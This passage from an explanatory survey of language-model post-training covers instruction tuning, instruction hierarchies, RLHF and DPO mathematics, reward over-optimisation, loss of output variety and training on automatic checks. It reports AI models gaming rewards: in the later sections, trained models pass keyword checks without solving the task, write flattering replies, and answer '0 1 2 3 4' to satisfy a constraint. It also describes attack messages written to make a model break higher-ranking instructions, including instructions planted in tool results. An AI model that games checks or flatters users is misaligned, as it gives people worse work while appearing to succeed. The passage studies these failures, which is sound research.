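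In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on tasks phrased as written instructions. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and left the type being tested out of the tuning data, so the version tested on translation was tuned without any translation datasets. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. For this comparison, the researchers used separate development data to choose FLAN's best template.

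Written instructions were important to this result. When the researchers tuned the model with only the task and dataset names before each input, a format close to a control code, it did substantially worse on new types of task.

### What carries over to new requests

FLAN's scores on unfamiliar tasks generally rose as Wei and colleagues added more types of task to the training data, up to the seven types they tried. Tuning helped less on tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets.

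Instruction tuning improved performance on unfamiliar tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but reduced it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

Smaller models have since done much better. InstructGPT followed requests well with only 1.3 billion parameters, though its training also used rewards. An and colleagues tuned two Gemma 2 models on responses alone, and human judges rated as acceptable 84% of the responses from the 2-billion-parameter model and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter model. The threshold in the FLAN study is therefore probably specific to its models, data and tests. Larger models still benefit more. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that larger Llama models outperformed smaller ones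 after training on the same examples, and improved faster as the number of examples grew.

Training on a narrow task can also improve a model's responses to other kinds of instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* describes a version of Llama-2-7B tuned only to write poems from their titles. When asked for something unlike a poem, such as a recipe, it usually responded in an ordinary style. It won 22.9% of comparisons with a version tuned on varied instructions, while the base model won 2.4%. A version tuned on chess games won 2.1%, no better than the base model.

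Three handwritten rules worked about as well as the poems. One gradually raised the probability of ending the response, another penalised repetition, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens. With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Tuning therefore works partly in a simple way, by making the model begin its output like an answer and stop in time.

### New behaviour or existing ability?

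Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, its initial training to predict text, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on their 1,000 examples, without any rewards, and named the result LIMA.

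Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response, or found the two equally good, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 of LIMA's responses by hand and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned Llama 2 models write responses, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and most of the larger differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "Remember". But the researchers gave the base model the tuned model's preceding words at each position, and a few early words can determine the rest of a response. The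 high agreement is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge used in the responses, and weaker evidence that its own responses would have been nearly as good.

They then tried replacing tuning with a prompt that gave base models three polished examples and some general rules. On the researchers' own test, the best base models prompted this way matched or beat tuned ones.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated this on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test in which GPT-4 scores responses from 1 to 10. With the three-example prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 7.71 on the first turn and 5.09 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 8.51 for the tuned version. Some of the gap came from the prompt, which had no examples with a second turn. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score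 from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Developers had tuned those models on far more than three examples, and often with rewards, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning using the same high-quality examples. The two methods were nearly equal on first turns, but tuning was clearly better on second turns.

Tuning on responses alone, without instructions, nearly matched full instruction fine-tuning in overall comparisons. Even before tuning, Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to another instruction 80.4% of the time, and tuning did not improve that figure. But An and colleagues found a difference when they tuned Llama 3.1 8B both ways. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, the model met 69% of them after tuning on responses alone and 77% after tuning on instruction-response pairs.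 Learning from pairs therefore seems to help a model meet the details of a request.

#### Style and skill

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that preference tests like LIMA's reward style too heavily. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-tuned model answered 14.7% of test problems correctly, and the maths-tuned model 46.5%. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's responses 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned model's only 0.24%.

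Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification. Still, 1,000 maths problems is very little training, so the base model may already have had much of the ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the matter by measuring how much information a model needs to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

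C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

P is a program that adapts the model. Its length includes any prompt, training examples or extra weights it uses. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths problems. The untuned models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, 68.5%. It never scored above 26.6% with random weights in place of the pretrained ones.

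Pretraining therefore supplies most of what a model needs to follow instructions. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also suggests that tuned models still depend on patterns in their pretraining data. But 3 megabytes is a lot of information for a change of style, though tiny compared with the terabytes used in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for "superficial", and part of the dispute is about what that word means. In practice, a few examples can make a base model answer requests, but meeting exact requirements and handling later turns well takes more training.

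### What demonstrations leave out

Instruction fine-tuning provides no direct signal about which of a model's own responses are bad. In the colour example, suppose the base model also gave "Red" a probability of 0.3 and "Purple" 0.05. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is p − 1 for the demonstrated token and p for every other token, where p is the token's probability. Training on "Blue" therefore pushes the logit of "Red" down six times as hard as that of "Purple", although "Red" is correct and "Purple" is wrong. Other examples may use "Red" as the answer and push its logit back up, but nothing in the loss identifies "Purple" as a mistake.

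For the same reason, a demonstration of exactly 100 words does not show that 101 would have been a failure. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts training on fixed demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which grades the model's own responses.

Demonstrations may also teach a model to state things it does not know. Suppose an expert's response gives an obscure painter's birth year, which the model never learned. The loss falls if the model becomes more likely to write that year and rises if it becomes more likely to write "I don't know". The model can memorise this one date, but it may also learn to name a year whenever someone asks for one. InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text, but this does not show how often demonstrations have this effect, because those tasks did not depend on remembered facts and InstructGPT was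 also trained with rewards.

Tuning can also make a model somewhat less capable. When An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 instruction pairs, its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9% to 56.2%. Gemma 2 9B's average fell from 64.9% to 60.5%.

No training set can include every combination of constraints. The 36 types of constraint in Vasileva's test allow 376,992 different sets of five, and 100,000 responses with five constraints each could cover at most about a quarter of them. Models generalise to some extent, so they do not need to see every combination, but most training examples are much simpler than the hardest requests. According to Kutomanov, existing datasets have no more than ten explicit requirements per example. He describes a newer training set, RECAST, whose examples have many more, extracted from real prompts. Fine-tuning on RECAST made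 models better at following complex instructions.

### When the developer and the user disagree

An assistant's input often combines text from several people. A shop's developer might tell it to discuss only the shop's products, while a customer asks for help with homework. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

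OpenAI now ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. In this scheme, system messages come from the company that provides the model, and tool messages contain results such as web pages. Guo and colleagues define the rule with sets of acceptable responses. B_0 contains every possible response and C_i contains those that the i-th source allows, starting from the top:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they do not

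If the developer asks for German and the user asks for fewer than 80 words, the model should do both. If the user asks for English instead, the model should ignore that request.

Stating this order in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make a model follow it. It helped little on IHEval, an earlier benchmark cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

Training works better. Guo and colleagues had a model write messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking instruction, and rewarded GPT-5-Mini when a program confirmed that it had followed the instruction. On a separate test, its compliance rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

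Artificial conflicts between instructions can also be used to teach a model to obey the system message over the user. For *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues created 9,544 pairs of instructions in which each instruction is to process the other as text. In one pair, the system instruction is to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's instruction is to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The researchers trained two models to prefer the response that obeyed the system message.

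On four other benchmarks, they then divided performance with a conflict by performance without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Worse performance without a conflict would also raise the ratio, but average scores on conflict-free tasks changed by less than two points. Chen and colleagues did not test the models against attackers who adapt to the new training.

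In *IH-Benchmark*, a broader comparison, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations. The system message contained the developer's instructions, with no separate developer message. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, and the user over instructions planted in tool results 69.6% of the time.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
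|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Size does not explain these differences. Gemma 4 31B did far better than the older Qwen3 235B, which has more than seven times as many parameters but uses only 22 billion of them per token. Compliance also depended on the rule. Across all 32 configurations, models obeyed limits on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

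A developer can make a model more likely to follow a rule by also telling it to ignore attempts to override the rule. When users directly asked models to break a rule, average compliance with the rule was 78.3% if the system message only stated it and 93.2% if the message included this added instruction. For Qwen3 235B, the addition raised compliance from 33.1% to 70.6%, still far below GPT-5.4's compliance with the plain rule.

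## How does training on a reward change what a model writes?

Unlike instruction fine-tuning, training on a reward uses the model's own responses and can penalise the bad ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Judging which of two responses is better is often easier than writing an expert response (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*), so RLHF starts by having people rank several responses to the same prompt, usually sampled from an instruction-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no further human labels.

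A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. It is often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two of these scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss for that comparison is

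−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt does not change it.

### Maximising reward while staying close to the start

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise

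E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_0)

where p_0 is the model before this step, p is the model during training, and

KL(p ‖ p_0) = Σ_y p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / p_0(y|x))

This KL divergence is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model moves probability to responses that were rare at the start. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety.

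The distribution that maximises this objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, let

Z = Σ_y p_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

p*(y|x) = p_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the second line gives r = β log(p*/p_0) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible p is p*.

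Suppose a good response has a starting probability of 1% and a reward of 1, while every other response has a reward of 0. At β = 0.2, the good response's weight is 0.01 × e^5 = 1.48, against 0.99 for the rest, so its new probability is 60%. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.01 × e^10 = 220, and the new probability is 99.6%. At β = 1, the new probability is 2.7%.

So the optimum reweights responses that the model could already produce. A response with a starting probability of one in a billion becomes about 22,000 times more likely at β = 0.1 but still appears only about twice in 100,000 samples. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Every other response keeps some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats as a guarantee against collapse to a few outputs. The guarantee is weak in practice, since a model that gives one response 99.6%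 of the time satisfies it.

In practice, training only approximates p*. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them and adjusts the weights in small steps. Even a good response receives no reward if the model never samples it, although the model may still learn to write it by generalising from similar ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. Any language model p is the optimum for some reward, namely

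r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x) / p_0(y|x)) + β log Z

Z is impractical to calculate because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

−log σ( β log(p(y_w|x) / p_0(y_w|x)) − β log(p(y_l|x) / p_0(y_l|x)) )

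Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a fixed set of comparisons between responses, with no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

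The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls. The probability they lose goes to other responses, which nobody has compared.

### When a higher score means a worse response

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so training a language model to score ever higher on it may eventually make responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between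 pairs of responses. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to write responses that scored higher on the proxy.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

with constants a and b. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the reward is b × d. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, which moves the peak further out and higher. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reward peaks at 1.8. Reducing b to 0.33 raises the peak to about 2.5.

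More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using a 6-billion-parameter language model did not make over-optimisation worse. It gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result comes from only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may break down once models can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

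The likely cause of the fall in quality is that training moves the model towards unusual text, on which the proxy's scores are no longer accurate. Random errors in the reward cannot explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, quality rises half as much as the score and never declines.

At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the KL penalty than without it, so the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

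Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data allows a developer to go. In their theoretical model, M comparisons and a KL budget of K limit the average gain in true reward to

σ_R √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where σ_R is the spread of true rewards and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this limit. Each additional unit of KL budget therefore needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to support it.

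Aouad and colleagues tested their formula for the predicted rise and fall with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But they optimised by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, so the formula still needs testing with reinforcement learning. DPO omits the reward model but does not avoid the problem. A 2024 study they cite found the same rise and fall with DPO-style training.

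### Length and flattery

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature from accurate labels. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, it may reward length even where extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

Training on a reward can turn raters' slight preference for flattery into a near-certain habit in the model. Suppose two responses are equally useful, but one praises the user's idea, and raters choose it 60% of the time. An accurate reward model scores the flattering response higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If both responses start out equally likely, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the flattering one by e^(log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58, so the model flatters in 98% of these cases.

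The same arithmetic applies when no answer is wrong. If 60% of people like formal letters and 40% like casual ones, the trained model writes formal letters almost every time. It would match the 60/40 split only if β = 1 and the two styles started out equally likely. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not help, because the reward model would only learn their majority preference more precisely.

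Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out this kind of error because it defines the gold model's choices as correct. Its curves may therefore understate how far a model trained on human choices can drift from what people need.

### Less variety

*Spectrum Tuning* reports 21 comparisons between tuned models and their base versions, covering three model families. The tuned models were worse at matching a target distribution in 20 of them. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the stages of tuning on one base model, Llama 3.1. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions produced 7 far too often. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its choices were much closer to even.

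The models also played hide and seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and searched the most likely hiding place. A player who hid at random would win about 86% of rounds.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rounds won, 8B | Rounds won, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| After instruction fine-tuning | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| After DPO as well | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 22.4% | 33.2% |

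Both instruction fine-tuning and DPO made the models much more predictable, and the final training stage had little further effect. The larger model won more often here, but its random number choices were less evenly distributed than the smaller model's.

The narrowing also affects ordinary requests. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

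Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those similarity scores overstate the problem. Two responses to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score highly even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Neither study asked people to answer the same requests, so it is unclear how much more varied human writing would be.

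### Which stage of training narrows the output?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three post-training routes from the same base model. They measured the average difference in meaning between 16 responses to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The figures give this difference as a percentage of the base model's.

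| Route | Instruction fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate reasoning traces from just two other models. The ordinary assistant learned from a wider mix of sources, kept more variety at that stage and lost more during DPO. The training data therefore seems to matter as much as the method. The third model was trained with rewards from automatic checks and kept nearly all its variety, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's output. But this training also did little to improve the model's writing. Its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the other two final models.

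Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, which can differ from one another in many ways, and losing that part was an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing to the base model. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. When asked for metaphors on five new topics, the model strongly favoured one comparison for most of them, although none of those comparisons had appeared in the training data. Adding a single example of the favourite comparison for each topic raised its share of the model's metaphors on that topic to between 48% and 92%. A single example comparing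 time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model learned an unlikely metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it.

Studies disagree about how much DPO reduces variety. Fortier and colleagues found that it only slightly increased similarity in the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 model families, because responses were already very similar after instruction fine-tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. Differences in the data could explain the disagreement, since DPO can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left.

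These results are compatible with base models being much more varied. A base model may give one answer, such as 7 or a river, only slightly more often than the alternatives. Later training then makes that difference much larger.

### Is the reward at fault, or the training?

If p*, the best possible solution, would have the same fault, a better training algorithm cannot help, and the developer has to change the reward or β.

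A preference for familiar text is one such fault. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour wording that feels typical, even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses rated equally correct. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness.

Suppose the reward is the true quality plus α log p_0(y|x), where α measures the preference for typical text. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

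p*(y|x) ∝ p_0(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Without this bias, two equally good responses keep their original ratio, so one that was three times as likely as the other stays three times as likely. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the ratio becomes 9 to 1, which fits the pattern of already likely responses becoming more dominant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 to 0.65 from log probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a 100-token response at β = 0.1 is only about 1.06. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the bias persists however many comparisons developers collect, because it comes from the raters.

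The objective can also reduce variety. Without a KL penalty, a response with a reward of 1.00 should completely replace one with 0.99. With the penalty at β = 0.1, two such responses that started out equally likely end up at 52.5% and 47.5%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards less variety, and that the penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare outcomes receive larger rewards. Yet Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and the version trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety, so real training can evidently stop well short of the objective's optimum.

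Other failures come from the training method. *ECHO* (2026) describes preference training that ruined a model's text while the model still ranked new pairs of responses accurately. The cause was a shift in the final activations that affected preferred and rejected responses alike. A loss based on the difference between the two barely changes when both shift together, so the shift can grow until one token scores higher than all the others. Across training runs, ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with an outside judge's scores, so runs that ranked more accurately tended to produce worse text. Penalising the shift prevented the collapse in runs up to three times as long as the original, with the same preference data.

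### Restoring variety

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to ask for several at once. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. They compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a list without probabilities. They scored variety as 100 minus the average percentage similarity in meaning between answers.

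| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling restored about two-thirds of the base model's variety, and larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. But most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Human judges saw little difference on jokes, rating the variety of a plain list at 2.93 out of 4 and that of a list with probabilities at 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise reports that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes worse.

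These gains suggest that methods other than retraining can help. Jiang and colleagues call for changes to training partly because a sampling method designed to increase variety still left 61% of response pairs above 0.8 in similarity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes during generation are not enough, but the change they tested was turning off reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased variety.

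A requested distribution is harder to achieve than variety alone. In principle, a reward can produce any target distribution t(y|x) that the starting model p_0 covers, if the developer sets r = β log(t/p_0). Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the target is 70% and 30%. At β = 0.1, B needs a reward 0.135 higher than A's. If the reward model gets this difference wrong by 0.1 in A's favour, the trained model answers A 86% of the time instead of 70%. Training a reward model on which answer people like better does not ensure that it is this precise, or even that it gives B the higher reward.

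Training on examples from the target distribution avoids this problem. *Spectrum Tuning* fine-tuned base models on sets of varied answers, such as different people's survey responses or draws from a random process. On seven new datasets, the models' probabilities were an average distance of 0.069 from the target, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the developers' own tuned versions. In 100 attempts at tasks with many valid answers, the new models gave an average of 36.7 different valid answers, and the developers' tuned versions gave 11.7.

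Models produced by this method were generally weaker than ordinary tuned models on standard tests of ability, and they often failed to meet requirements such as "In five words". The researchers suggest that developers may need separate models for good single answers and for realistic distributions, or a way to combine the two during generation.

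## Does rewarding models for passing automatic checks teach them to follow instructions?

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong qualities from people's comparisons. For some instructions, developers can replace it with a program that checks the response. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### One group of four responses

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program gives each a reward r_i, and the software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

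A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the response's advantage, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a shop wants a description of a brass lamp in fewer than 40 words, with the price and no exclamation marks. The model writes four responses:

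| Response | Result of the checks | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good description of 35 words | Passes | 1 | +1 |
| An excellent description of 48 words | Too long | 0 | −1 |
| A good description ending "Order today!" | Exclamation mark | 0 | −1 |
| "£60." | Passes | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so training favours "£60." as strongly as the good description. If only the first response had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

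The prompts therefore need to be neither too easy nor too hard. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) selected prompts whose checks a model passed only some of the time. Training on these prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, measured as the share of prompts on which it satisfied every constraint, from 72.6% to 83.7%. Training without this selection raised the score to 79.1%.

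### Familiar constraints and new ones

If this training teaches a model to follow instructions in general, practice on some types of constraint should help with others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced the IFBench benchmark to test this. The benchmark has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint not in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. When it was released in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, while even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

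The researchers conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so the gap in scores is due to the new constraints being harder as well as unfamiliar.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote another 29 types of constraint for training, called IFTrain, and kept them separate from the 58 in IFBench. Training on IFTrain and IFEval constraints raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is on types of constraint the model had never been rewarded for meeting.

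Variety in the training data helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave the best results, although IFBench prompts have at most two. Scores were also higher when the range of numbers in the training constraints included the test range and extended beyond it than when the two ranges did not overlap (for example, 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test). Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training noticeably lowered IFEval scores, so transfer between types of constraint was limited.

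Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO, using the same prompts and starting model. GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO led by only 30.6% to 29.3%, so most of its advantage was on familiar constraints.

### Passing the check without doing the task

The training also made the Tülu model worse at answering general requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares models' responses to such requests, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In one example of over-optimisation, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

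This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Guo and colleagues measured it with trap prompts excluded from training. One prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a model fails if it writes the word "title" there. When only programs supplied the reward, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on the traps rose as high as 65.7%, and a KL penalty did not solve the problem. Adding a judge model that checked whether the response served the request's purpose lowered the rate to 7.6%.

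In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in five setups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Rewarding the models for passing automatic checks raised their average IFBench score from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well their responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

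Some of that loss could come from obeying an awkward constraint, since it is hard to write a useful recipe without repeating a word. But ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraint before training, so it had previously written better answers under the same constraint.

Publicly released models show a similar pattern. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained further with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the DPO version but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the automatic checks may not be the only cause.

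DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00. IFBench counts this reply as a success. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint scores, so a high rank there may partly reflect replies like this one.

### Protecting the answer without a judge of each requirement

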